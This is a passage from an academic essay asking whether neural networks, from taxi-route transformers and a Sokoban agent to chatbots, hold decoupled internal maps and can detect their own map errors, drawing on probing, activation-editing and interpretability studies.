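| Routes with only legal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Destination reached despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The correction for position errors prevented about two thirds of the illegal routes but only about a quarter of the failures after detours. Position errors therefore explain some of the network's failures. The rest may have other causes, or the correction may be too weak.

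Beckmann and colleagues also doubt that the compression test measures what it seems to. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same junction and could read the correct junction from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The test samples 30 continuations, and a single turn below the 1% threshold is enough for a pair to fail. If each continuation has 85 turns, and each turn independently has a one in a thousand chance of falling below the threshold, the chance of passing is

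0.999³⁰ˣ⁸⁵ ≈ 0.08

Even a network that represents its position exactly at the start can get a low compression score if it makes occasional errors later. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. This is a good reason not to treat a low compression score as proof of a bad map.

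However, their defence applies only to networks trained on random walks. When they ran the same measurements on a network trained on the shortest routes, it did much worse:

| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Junctions to which the taxi could usually be moved | 14.9% | 94.0% |
| Next junctions read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% |
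| Destination reached despite detours | 0.0% | 63.1% |

The network trained on the shortest routes was also smaller, but its size is unlikely to explain its poor score. A network trained on the varied shortest routes was as large as the one trained on random walks, and it scored about as badly as the small one. The method of reading the activations may matter more, since Vafa and colleagues' probe had identified the current junction 91% of the time in a network trained on the shortest routes. But the failure to move the taxi and the collapse after detours suggest that such a network makes little use of whatever map it has. It does have a working sense of direction, which may be enough, combined with memories of common routes, to find the shortest way until a detour forces it off course.

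## Can the internal map work when its object is absent?

One of the Manhattan networks receives no input from the streets while it plans a route. It is given only a start, a destination and the turns so far, and must rely on its training to work out which junction each turn leads to. A person in Europe using a map to plan a walk through Tokyo is in a similar position. This is strong decoupling, in which the whole system lacks causal contact with the thing represented. In weak decoupling, only the representation and its consumer lack that contact. The network trained on random walks is a good candidate for having a strongly decoupled map, because a turn usually activates the vector for the correct next junction, and the network chooses its next turn accordingly.

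Language models seem to meet the condition even more easily, which is a reason to distrust it.

### Everything is absent from a text

A text-only model never has contact with a harbour, so all its states concerning harbours are strongly decoupled. These include a state that simply occurs whenever the word "harbour" is in the prompt, which detects the word as a smoke alarm detects smoke. If the absence of a harbour is enough for that state to pass the test, the test doesn't exclude any states.

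One reply, which Williams considers in a footnote, is that the model does have indirect contact with harbours. Its states correlate with words, and words might correlate with things, if people tend to write "coconut" when there are coconuts around. He sees a serious difficulty with this, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, fictional or false. A further problem is that the model computes the same activations for a sentence about a harbour whether a harbourmaster types it while looking out of her window or a novelist types it in the mountains. It would be odd if the model's state were decoupled in one case and not in the other.

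It makes more sense to look for contact at the network's input. On this stricter reading, a state is decoupled only if it does its work when the current input neither supplies nor triggers it. An input supplies a state if it contains the information in question, and triggers it if it contains a cue that regularly produces the state. Suppose a language model has learned the invented town from its training texts, including the straight road from the market past the station to the harbour. It might get any of these questions:

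- "The station is 900 metres from the harbour. How far is the harbour from the station?" The prompt supplies the distance, so the model can copy it.
- "Is the station closer to the harbour or to the market?" The prompt triggers the states for all three places but doesn't supply the distances.
- "A woman walks down the road from the market to the harbour. What does she pass?" The prompt doesn't mention the station at all.

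In the last case, the model's state for the station passes the stricter test. Asking about distances is also a fair test of a map, because a map works by representing the relations between places, and the prompt doesn't state those relations.

However, "triggers" must mean more than "causes", because with fixed weights, a transformer's input determines all its activations. If the station's vector becomes active, the question about the market and the harbour caused it, whether the model used its stored layout, in which the station lies between the other two, or a loose association between all the words connected with the town. An experimenter could distinguish these by asking about a walk from the station to the harbour. An association would activate the market's vector too, although the woman doesn't pass the market on that walk.

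A transformer also keeps access to its whole prompt, since attention can draw on any earlier token. For a language model, we can therefore call decoupling strong if nothing in the prompt supplies or triggers the state, and weak if something does but the state and its consumer then operate without drawing on that part of the prompt again. Weak decoupling is hard to establish because the experimenter has to show that the model didn't attend to that part again.

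### More or less contact

Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, argue that contact comes in degrees, whereas the definitions above treat it as something a state either has or lacks. Their simplest example is a mechanism that computes a weighted average. Each value influences the result in proportion to its weight, so the mechanism can be coupled more strongly to some values than to others.

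The Kalman filter from Grush's theory works this way. When the emulator predicted that an elbow was at 30 degrees and the senses reported 34, the new estimate depended on K, the weight given to the difference:

| K | New estimate | Contact with the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34° | The measurement decides everything |
| 0.25 | 31° | The prediction dominates |
| 0 | 30° | The measurement has no effect |

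A system could use the same model to imagine movements and to make them if it could lower K to zero for imagining and raise it again before moving. Rutar and colleagues think the brain does something similar by changing how much weight it gives to prediction errors. They take up the philosopher Andy Clark's suggestion that we can imagine moving an arm without moving it because the brain temporarily gives little weight to error signals about the body's position. When this adjustment fails, the result may be echopraxia, in which people involuntarily copy movements they see.

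They also argue that some parts of the brain are normally more decoupled than others. The retina depends almost entirely on the light that reaches it. The first visual area of the cortex is somewhere in the middle. Chong and colleagues (2016) found that activity there carried information about an object's rotation that was absent from the visual input, so other parts of the brain must have supplied it. The most decoupled regions are a group that becomes active when people daydream or plan and pay little attention to their surroundings.

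Rutar and colleagues distinguish decoupling from detachment, a stricter notion they take from Gärdenfors. A detached representation stands for something that is neither present nor triggered by a recent situation. A decoupled representation can be about an object that is present, if its causal connection to that object is loose enough. The stricter reading proposed for language models is close to detachment.

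Treating contact as a matter of degree is realistic and lets experimenters measure how much a state changes when its input does. But a high degree of decoupling doesn't make something a map. A broken unit whose activation never changes is completely independent of its input, and it represents nothing. Rutar and colleagues claim only that adjusting the degree of decoupling helps a system behave successfully. Their evidence is mostly cases such as echopraxia, where the adjustment seems to go wrong. They propose a more direct test comparing two groups of artificial agents, only one of which can make the adjustment.

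### Rats at rest

Place cells in rats are the standard biological example of a decoupled map. Before anyone had recorded from these cells, the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a roundabout route to a goal switched immediately to a more direct one when he blocked the familiar path. He inferred that they had something like a map. Rutar and colleagues warn that some attempts to repeat his result failed, so they give more weight to recordings from the hippocampus.

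A place cell normally fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. It can also fire when the rat is elsewhere, especially during rest or sleep and at points where the rat has to choose a direction. The cells often fire in an order that matches a run through a maze, which neuroscientists call replay. If the rat is asleep in its cage, the whole animal is out of contact with the maze, as strong decoupling requires. At a fork, the decoupling is only weak, because the rat is touching the floor and looking at the walls while cells fire for places further on.

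Replay alone doesn't show that the rat has a map, because the rat could just be repeating remembered sequences. A map can also be used to plan a route that nobody has taken. The rat's replay does seem to go beyond repetition. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023) note in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* that replay can construct sequences the animal never experienced, and that it respects the current spatial constraints. They propose that the brain picks each step of a replay partly at random, favouring experiences that are strong and similar to the last one, and avoiding those it has just replayed. If they are right, a fairly simple process could produce new routes, provided that similarity reflects how the places connect.

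The replayed route also has to affect what the rat does. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that rats worked out a better route by trial and error within about two hours, and that their replays represented an efficient path before they began to take it. It also reports that such replays were necessary for the new behaviour to become stable. This is good evidence of a map that guides behaviour when it isn't simply following the animal's position. The rats were still learning the task, though, so the experiment supports weak decoupling more clearly than strong.

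Facchin allows that the brain's spontaneous activity might contain a map. If it does, replay would be an obvious place to look for it. Single place cells also respond to smells and touch, but a whole sequence of place-cell firing that matches a possible path is harder to explain as a response to either.

### A network with its input switched off

Artificial networks can produce something like replay without anyone designing them to. *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks* (Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues, 2025) studies recurrent networks, whose activity at each moment depends on their own activity a moment earlier. An experimenter can therefore switch off the input and watch what the network does next, which isn't possible with a transformer.

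Krishna and colleagues simulated an animal moving around a room and trained networks to track its position. The networks received only the animal's velocity, so they had to add up its movements to estimate where it was. Their output had to match the activity of simulated place cells. The researchers also added random noise to each network's activity.

To do well at this task, a network has to use its input and also correct for the noise. Krishna and colleagues derive an approximately optimal rule for changing the activity r:

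change in r = (pull towards familiar states) + (update from movement) + noise

The pull is σ² × d log p(r)/dr, where σ² is the variance of the noise and p(r) measures how often the network is in state r during the task. It moves the activity towards more common states, because an unusual state is probably the result of noise. If we remove the input, the update from movement disappears, but the pull and the noise remain. The noise then moves the network between states, and the pull keeps it close to those that occur during the task. If the variance of the noise also doubles, the theory predicts that the network will visit each state exactly as often as it did during the task.

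A one-dimensional example shows why the noise has to double. Suppose the animal lives in a corridor and spends most of its time near the middle, so that its position follows a bell curve with a variance of v = 4 square metres. For this curve, the pull at distance x from the middle is −σ²x/v, which means that it is twice as strong at 2 metres as at 1 metre. When noise of variance n competes with a pull of this kind, the resulting spread is

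variance of the wandering = n × v / (2σ²)

With ordinary noise (n = σ²), the variance is only 2 square metres, so the network moves around the right part of the corridor but stays too close to the middle. Doubling the noise (n = 2σ²) raises the variance to 4 square metres, the same as during the task.

In the simulations, the trained networks behaved roughly as predicted. Without input, their estimated position moved smoothly around the room and covered it much as before, though less evenly. When the simulated animal had mostly stayed in a ring around the centre of the room during training, the networks' estimates also stayed in the ring afterwards. These results didn't require doubling the noise, and they also appeared in a different type of recurrent network. Networks trained without noise could still produce a similar overall distribution, but each run explored less of the room, and adding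 noise afterwards made their estimates jump about erratically.

The networks' states form a smooth map of the room that stays active when the network has no input, so in that respect the map is completely decoupled. However, it doesn't guide anything. Krishna and colleagues trained the networks to estimate position, not to choose routes, and nothing uses the wandering activity to plan. If this activity were read as the animal's location, it would usually be wrong, because the animal isn't moving. A sleeping rat's brain similarly has to prevent replay from being mistaken for the rat's location. Gładziejewski's definition requires a decoupled representation to guide action, so these networks don't meet it in either its weak or its strong form.

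The networks also don't clearly replay routes. The theory predicts how often a network will visit each state, but not the order of the visits, which a route requires. Krishna and colleagues tested the order in networks that tracked which way a head was facing. When the head had mostly turned counter-clockwise during training, the networks' activity without input also tended to move that way, but less clearly and with reversals. Krishna and colleagues conclude that replay in a part of the brain need not mean that the brain uses that part to generate imagined experiences. Replay might be a by-product of learning to keep track of something despite noise. That is a good reason to ask for evidence that replay is used, in rats as well as in networks.

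### Looking ahead by design

Engineers can also build this use of an internal map into a program. MuZero, a game-playing program (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2020), has a learned model of its environment and a separate procedure for searching it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) explains that the procedure uses the model to predict what different moves would lead to, and the program then chooses the move with the best long-run prospects.

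This is close to Gładziejewski's car with a miniature track. The program tries out moves inside the model before making one in the game, and the search procedure is an obvious consumer of the model. The search works from positions that the model has predicted and the game hasn't reached. But the decoupling is weak, because the program as a whole still gets the current position from the game. The design doesn't establish whether the model is a map, since a model can be useful for choosing moves even if it leaves out much of the board.

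MuZero was designed to plan this way, so its behaviour is also weak evidence about what networks develop by themselves. An agent without a built-in model is a more interesting case.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Bush and colleagues studied an agent of this kind playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because the player can't pull boxes, and pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting the effects of its actions. It is a recurrent network with three layers, each of which keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid. The network updates these activations three times before each move. It learned from 250 million moves.

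The experimenters suspected that the agent might store a plan as a set of arrows, one for each square. They trained linear probes to predict two things about a square from the activations at that position:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if at all
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if at all

Each probe takes 32 activations as input and chooses among five answers (four directions and "never"), so it has only 160 adjustable numbers and could hardly solve the puzzle itself. Probes trained on the board did much worse than probes trained on the activations, which suggests that the agent had computed something that isn't easy to read from the board.

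When Bush and colleagues drew the arrows for a whole level, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could also watch the agent change these paths. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and permanently cut the agent off from another box. After a few more updates, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found a different target for one of them.

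These are selected examples, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In 1,000 games, the experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of what it would later do became steadily more accurate over those updates. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from further processing inside the agent.

### Sending the agent the long way round

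To find out whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. As in the Othello experiments, they edited the agent's activations by adding vectors taken from the probes. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for an arrow pointing along the long route at a square near the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, and compared the results with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

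| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's path | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between sets, so disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent elsewhere. The trained vectors still did much better, especially in the third layer. Probes also decoded a different plan from the agent's activations after the edit, as we would expect if the edit changed the behaviour by changing the plan. "Never" may affect the agent in the same way as a wall across the short route, but even then the agent would be choosing its first moves because of something several squares ahead.

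The arrows are much more like a map than a single concept is. Each arrow belongs to a square, and the arrows are useful only in combination, since a path with a gap doesn't get a box to its target. However, the agent's designers built part of this arrangement in by choosing an architecture whose activations already form a grid the same size as the board, whereas Othello-GPT received only a list of moves.

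It's less clear what is absent. The fact that the plan is about future pushes, which can't affect the present, proves very little by itself. A falling barometer also indicates a storm that hasn't arrived, but it is still a detector because the current air pressure determines its reading. Unlike the barometer's reading, the agent's plan can change while the board stays the same. The agent can reject a route because of what would happen further along, without pushing the box to find out.

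Bush and colleagues also gave the agent levels in which it did not appear. It still formed plans for the boxes, so this process doesn't depend on the agent having a position on the board. But the boxes, walls and targets were all there. None of these experiments removes the board, so the decoupling is weak. An experimenter could test for strong decoupling by blanking out the board once the agent had formed a plan. If the agent could carry on for several moves, and even replace a route it had been forced to abandon, it would be working from a stored layout.

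The edited boards in Othello-GPT are also only weakly decoupled, because the move list was still in the model's input while its later layers used a board that contradicted those moves.

### Thinking about aquariums

People can keep something in mind while doing something unrelated, such as planning dinner while copying out an address. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can do the same. The experimenters asked several versions of the chatbot Claude to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". They measured how closely the activations at each token of the sentence matched a vector for the word.

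The match was above its normal level in certain layers, although the sentence had nothing to do with aquariums. It was weaker, but still above normal, when the model was told not to think about them. Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to asking it directly. The basic result held for every model tested, including the less capable ones.

The prompt contains the word "aquariums" in every version. Its presence alone could explain why the match stayed above normal when the model was supposed to avoid the concept, but not why the two instructions had different effects. The model must therefore also have responded to what it was asked to do with the word. However, attention could still fetch the word from the prompt at every token, so the decoupling from the input is weak at best.

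The model also doesn't need the concept for this task, since it writes the same sentence whether or not it is "thinking" about aquariums. No one has shown that anything uses the extra activity while it writes. And it holds only a single concept. To test for a map, the experimenters could describe a town, ask the model to keep it in mind while copying the sentence, remove the description, and then ask which of two places is closer to the station. If the description stayed in the prompt, the model could simply find the answer there when asked.

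### Words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

A newer method can find concepts that the experimenter didn't put into the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the "Jacobian lens", which lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. To build the lens for a layer, the experimenters calculated how a small change to that layer's activations would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

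J = average of (change in the final layer / change in this layer)

J is a matrix because each layer has many activations. Multiplying a new activation vector by J and then applying the model's usual last step ranks every token in its vocabulary. In one prompt, a state for France might lead to "Paris" only because the question asked for a capital. Averaging across a thousand varied texts should mostly cancel out such circumstances and leave the words that the state generally makes the model more likely to use.

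The lens includes effects on later words, so it should be able to detect some forms of planning. If a model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet chose the last word before starting the line, that word might appear in the lens several words before it appeared in the text. This would be weak decoupling of a single word, because the ending of the first line would have helped to trigger the choice.

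In one example, the experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it wrote the five numbers, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Neither "halfway" nor "done" was in the prompt or the answer, which is an improvement on the aquarium experiment. But the input still triggered these concepts, since the model could see which numbers it had already written, so the decoupling is again at most weak. "Halfway" also only tracks progress through the count, which makes it closer to a gauge reading than to a map.

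There is better evidence that the model uses states of this kind. When the experimenters suppressed the part of its activity that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Its reasoning seems to depend on concepts it hasn't written down. But this general result doesn't show that the model needed "halfway" in order to count.

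*A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Claude's developer, Anthropic, opens with examples of what people are conscious of, such as a deliberate plan about where to go shopping. A plan like that usually involves several places and how they are related, for instance that the baker is on the way to the market. The lens can't easily reveal anything similar because, in its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and no single token means "500 metres from the market and 900 from the harbour". The experimenters describe the lens as approximate and incomplete, and mention extensions for longer phrases. A list of separate words therefore doesn't show that the model has no map.

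The lens could still help experimenters look for such a map. Suppose the station in the invented town has a green door and the library has a red one. An experimenter asks a model that knows the town what colour door a woman passes between the market and the harbour. If "station" appears in the lens and the model answers "green", it has probably used a place that neither the question nor the answer mentions. The experimenters can swap two words in the model's activations while leaving everything else unchanged. If swapping "station" for "library" changed the answer to "red", that would confirm that the model had used an absent place, though only as a single concept. To show that it had used a map, the experimenter would also have to show that the station came up because it lies between the market and the harbour.

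## Can a network tell that its internal map is wrong?

While a network plans with an internal map of something absent, it can't check the map against the thing itself. An error may have no effect until new input arrives, and even then the network may not register it. When researchers say that a model "knows" it is wrong, they could mean several different things. Suppose a language model says that the library in the invented town is 400 metres from the station, when it is really 1,200. An experimenter might establish any of the following:

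- Error: the model's answer is wrong.
- Readable error: she can predict from the model's activations that the answer is wrong.
- Used signal: the model itself uses this information to change course, for instance by withdrawing the answer.
- Map mismatch: the information concerns a conflict between the model's internal layout and the town, or evidence about the town.

A network meets Gładziejewski's condition on error detection only if it uses a signal about a mismatch between its map and what the map represents. An error that researchers can read from the network's internal states doesn't meet the condition if the network itself doesn't use it. The signal must also concern the map, so a model that goes back and fixes a spelling mistake has used an error signal but hasn't thereby met the condition.

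The source of the error matters too. Besides map errors and position errors, a model can make an output error, in which it has the layout and position right but still gives the wrong answer, as when someone reads a map correctly but says "left" when she means "right".

### Networks with a comparator built in

Artificial predictive coding networks, which are based on the predictive coding theory of the brain, have the comparator that a standard transformer lacks. Each layer predicts the activations of the layer below, and separate error units hold the difference between the predicted and actual activations. The network adjusts its activations in small steps to reduce these differences. During learning, it also adjusts its weights, but more slowly.

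A robot in the invented town can illustrate the computation. Its map puts the market 500 metres behind the station and the harbour 900 metres ahead. The robot's estimate of its own position, in metres past the station, is z, which starts at 0. It therefore predicts that the harbour is 900 metres away, but its sensor measures 700. It then repeats this step:

new z = old z + k × (predicted distance − measured distance)

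With k = 0.5, the first step moves z to 100. The robot now predicts 800 metres, which halves the difference. The next two steps move z to 150 and 175, approaching 200, where the prediction matches the measurement.

If the robot is 200 metres past the station, it has detected and corrected a position error. But if it is at the station and the harbour is only 700 metres away, the same steps would still take z to 200 and reduce the difference to zero, leaving the robot with a wrong position as well as a wrong map. A zero difference at the comparator therefore doesn't guarantee that the map is right.

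A second landmark would help. If the robot also measures 700 metres back to the market, the two distances add up to 1,400 metres, as on the map, so it was wrong about its position. If it measures 500 metres, it is at the station and the map has the harbour in the wrong place. To correct the map, the network has to change the stored distance, which it can't do if the distance is in weights that its engineers have stopped from changing.

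These networks are designed to use their error signals, but those signals need not concern a map. A network could predict the next frame of a video by extrapolating current motion. Its error units would respond whenever a ball bounced, even though the network didn't represent the room's layout. Researchers would need separate evidence, like that found in Othello-GPT, that the predictions come from a structural correspondence.

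Some agents use prediction error to decide where to go. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the training program rewards it when the prediction is wrong. This encourages the agent to explore places that its model predicts badly, which can improve its map. The standard problem is a television showing random static, which is impossible to predict. The error stays high, so the agent may keep watching even if its map of the room is perfect. A test for error detection therefore needs a control for observations that are surprising even when the map is correct. In many of these agents, the reward only changes the weights during training and never reaches the agent as an input. Whether such an agent detects its own errors then depends on whether we count the training program as part of the agent.

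### Does training loss count?

The same question arises for every language model, because a comparator accompanies the model throughout pre-training. The training program looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and computes the loss:

loss = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose a training text gives the distance from the station to the library as 1,200 metres, and treat the number as a single token. If the network gives that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If the program's later changes to the weights raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7.

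There is a good case for counting this as error detection. The program compares a prediction with a fact about the text and uses the result to change any layout the weights contain. It also does more than the scrape counter in Gładziejewski's car, which couldn't identify what to repair. The program works backwards through the network's connections to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If part of an animal's brain did this, we would probably say that the animal detected its errors.

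But that part would belong to the animal and would keep working throughout its life, whereas developers normally disconnect the training program before they release a model. Even during training, the loss isn't one of the network's activations, so no later layer can respond to it. Training can therefore correct errors in the network's map without the network detecting them, and it doesn't by itself make the network better at finding the errors that remain.

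The loss also measures how far the network's predictions are from the text, so training on guidebooks that put the library in the wrong place would push a network's correct layout towards the same mistake.

Both answers are reasonable because they concern different systems. The network and the training program together detect prediction errors, and if the network contains a map, some of these errors will come from the map. The released network doesn't necessarily keep this ability after training. Whether a chatbot can tell that its map is wrong is a question about the released network.

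However, training could build a comparator into the weights. A text that has contradicted one prediction may contradict another, so registering the contradiction could help a network predict the rest. A transformer can make this comparison because, when a later token arrives, attention can retrieve the state that produced an earlier prediction. But attention at a given layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a comparison in the middle of the network can't use a result that first appears near the top.

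### Signs of a wrong answer

Studies of language models have mostly looked for errors that can be read from the model's activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put questions from ten datasets to two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, then trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether each answer was right. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

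They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For one of the Mistral models, the scores were:

| Method | Trivia | Common sense | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score the model gave any token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
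| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe detects errors much better than asking the model does. On the common-sense questions, asking the model was worse than guessing, although its activations contained enough information to rank the answers correctly 92% of the time. An experimenter can therefore read errors from the activations that the model fails to report.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. For some types of question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, mainly where the model didn't tend to give the right answer. The researchers suggest that training a model to produce likely tokens may override whatever favours true answers.

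The probes may be detecting something less specific than an accurate map, such as uncertainty, so they don't establish that the model has an accurate map and ignores it. Probes trained on one task rarely did better on another than a method that used only the model's output scores, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that these models encode truthfulness in several distinct ways, with no universal one.

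Another of their results suggests that map errors would be especially hard to detect from a model's activations. They sorted the trivia questions by the pattern of the 30 answers and trained probes to recognise each pattern. The probes were good at recognising questions that drew more than ten different answers (AUCs between 0.84 and 0.90), but much worse at recognising questions to which the model usually gave the same wrong answer (AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67). An error in a stored map should produce this second kind of mistake, because a model that has the library in the wrong place will keep putting it there. This evidence is indirect, because the probes classified questions rather than judging single answers, but it suggests that uncertainty is easier to detect in a model's activations than a firmly stored error.

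### Carrying on after the right answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often reach an answer, recheck it and try again, so they have more opportunity to use an error signal. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six of these models on mathematics and logic problems. They split each model's working into chunks that ended in an intermediate answer, and trained a small probe on the activations at the end of each chunk to predict whether that answer was right.

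Most of the probes had AUCs above 0.7, and one scored above 0.9 on a set of competition problems. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. Zhang and colleagues found that the probe did much worse on an ordinary Llama chat model than on a reasoning model trained from the same base model. Training on long worked solutions may therefore strengthen the signal.

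Part of the signal can't be a response to a mistake, because it appears before the answer does. A probe on one model was right 79% of the time at the end of a chunk. After only a tenth of the chunk's paragraphs, it was right about 65% of the time, which is still well above chance if right and wrong answers are about equally common. That early, the probe may be detecting that the problem is hard or that the approach looks promising. Such a forecast is useful, but it doesn't show that the network has found an error in its internal map.

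Zhang and colleagues also stopped the models once the probe was confident enough that an intermediate answer was correct. This cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy, so the models had often kept going after reaching an answer that the probe could identify as correct from their activations. The researchers conclude that the models fail to take advantage of this information.

The experiment shows that the models use the signal inefficiently, but they may still use it. For example, a model might start again more often when the signal is unfavourable and still make unnecessary checks. An experimenter could test this by changing the signal, leaving the working as it is, and seeing whether the model becomes more or less likely to try again. A wrong intermediate answer in a maths problem is usually a slip or a bad step in the working, and nothing in this study connects it to a stored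 layout.

### Sixteen apples

A study of simple addition goes further, because it identifies the parts of the network that do the checking. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small language models short solutions to problems such as adding 5 apples to 8 and asked whether the solution was valid. They put the errors in different places:

| Sum in the solution | Final answer | What the models did |
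|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | Usually caught the error |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | Usually caught the error |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | Often missed the error |

Each test paired a faulty solution with a correct one, and a model got credit only if it judged both correctly. When the error appeared in only one place, the models got between about 60% and 99% of the pairs right. When the solution repeated the error consistently, the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, got only 12% right.

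The models were mostly checking whether the two numbers matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a few attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, in the lower and middle layers. When the final answer matches the sum, these heads attend strongly from the answer's digits to the sum's digits. They then ran Qwen on a solution with 16 in both places, but replaced the activations of six of these heads with activations from a solution where only the sum was wrong. Qwen now usually judged the solution invalid. Replacing the activations of six other randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect, so the model uses the signal from the heads that compare the numbers.

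This signal is used, and it is a real example of the coherence checking that Bielecka and Miłkowski describe. But the check misses errors that affect both numbers in the same way, because the numbers still agree. A controller has the same weakness if its two speed indicators run off the same belt.

All four models gave the right answer every time when asked to complete the sums. But the checking took place in the middle layers, and a probe could read the correct sum only from activations in the higher layers. The correct sum therefore arrives too late for the check to use. Gładziejewski's car would have the same problem if its simulation finished only after the comparator had compared its readings.

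Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen, where the sum was available, into layer 1 at the next token. This improved the model's accuracy on consistent errors by around 81%, presumably in percentage points. The copying in effect supplied a missing connection between the sum and a comparator, and the model could evidently then use its own result to reject a wrong one.

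The error in this study is in the text, and the model's arithmetic is sound. Even if the missing connection were added, the model would be using stored information to find an error in the text. Detecting a map error requires the opposite, using the text to find an error in the stored information. Both checks can make the same comparison and find that 13 and 16 differ, but they require different corrections. A model that always treats its stored result as correct will attribute the error to the text even when the text is right.

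### An alarm for faulty code

An error signal may also reflect errors in the input rather than the model's own mistakes. Templeton and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, the method from the maze study, to extract up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an early version of the chatbot. The features respond both to examples of a concept and to discussions of it. One well-known feature responds to faulty code.

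A feature like this could be useful for finding bugs, but by itself it only detects bugs in whatever code the model is reading. It would concern the model's own errors only if the model had written the code. Even then, the bug would be a slip in the output unless it came from the model misunderstanding how the program works.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model's own code is correct. They gave Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems and tested the programs it wrote. They then searched for features whose activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted whether the program would fail.

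Their best feature for predicting failure has an F1 score of 0.821, which they describe as reliable. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures that set off the alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature detected failing programs with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. If 70% of the programs failed, which is consistent with the reported figures, a detector that flagged every program would do about as well, with a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.82. The feature's AUC, which doesn't reward flagging everything, was only about 0.6. The F1 score rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng made the model choose its tokens more randomly. They take this as evidence that the feature is robust, but the score would also rise if the more random choices made nearly all the programs fail.

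Another feature affects the code the model writes. Adding it to the activations fixed 4.04% of the faulty programs but broke 14.66% of the working ones. Altering the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature made 83.6% of its working programs fail, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the model seems to need the feature to write code, whether or not it is checking for errors.

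The study found one feature that weakly predicts failure and a different one that affects the code. An experimenter can read the first, but the study doesn't show that the model responds to it. Because this signal occurs before there is any code, it can at best forecast failure.

### The same mistake from someone else

A model may be able to find an error and still not look for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates inability from failure to check by giving models the same mistake in two forms. In one, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it must have the knowledge needed to correct the mistake.

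Tsui measures the gap with

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

For example, a model has a blind spot of 65% if it reaches the right answer after 80% of mistakes in the user's message but after only 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The problems ranged from trivial questions like the one above to ones with multi-step solutions.

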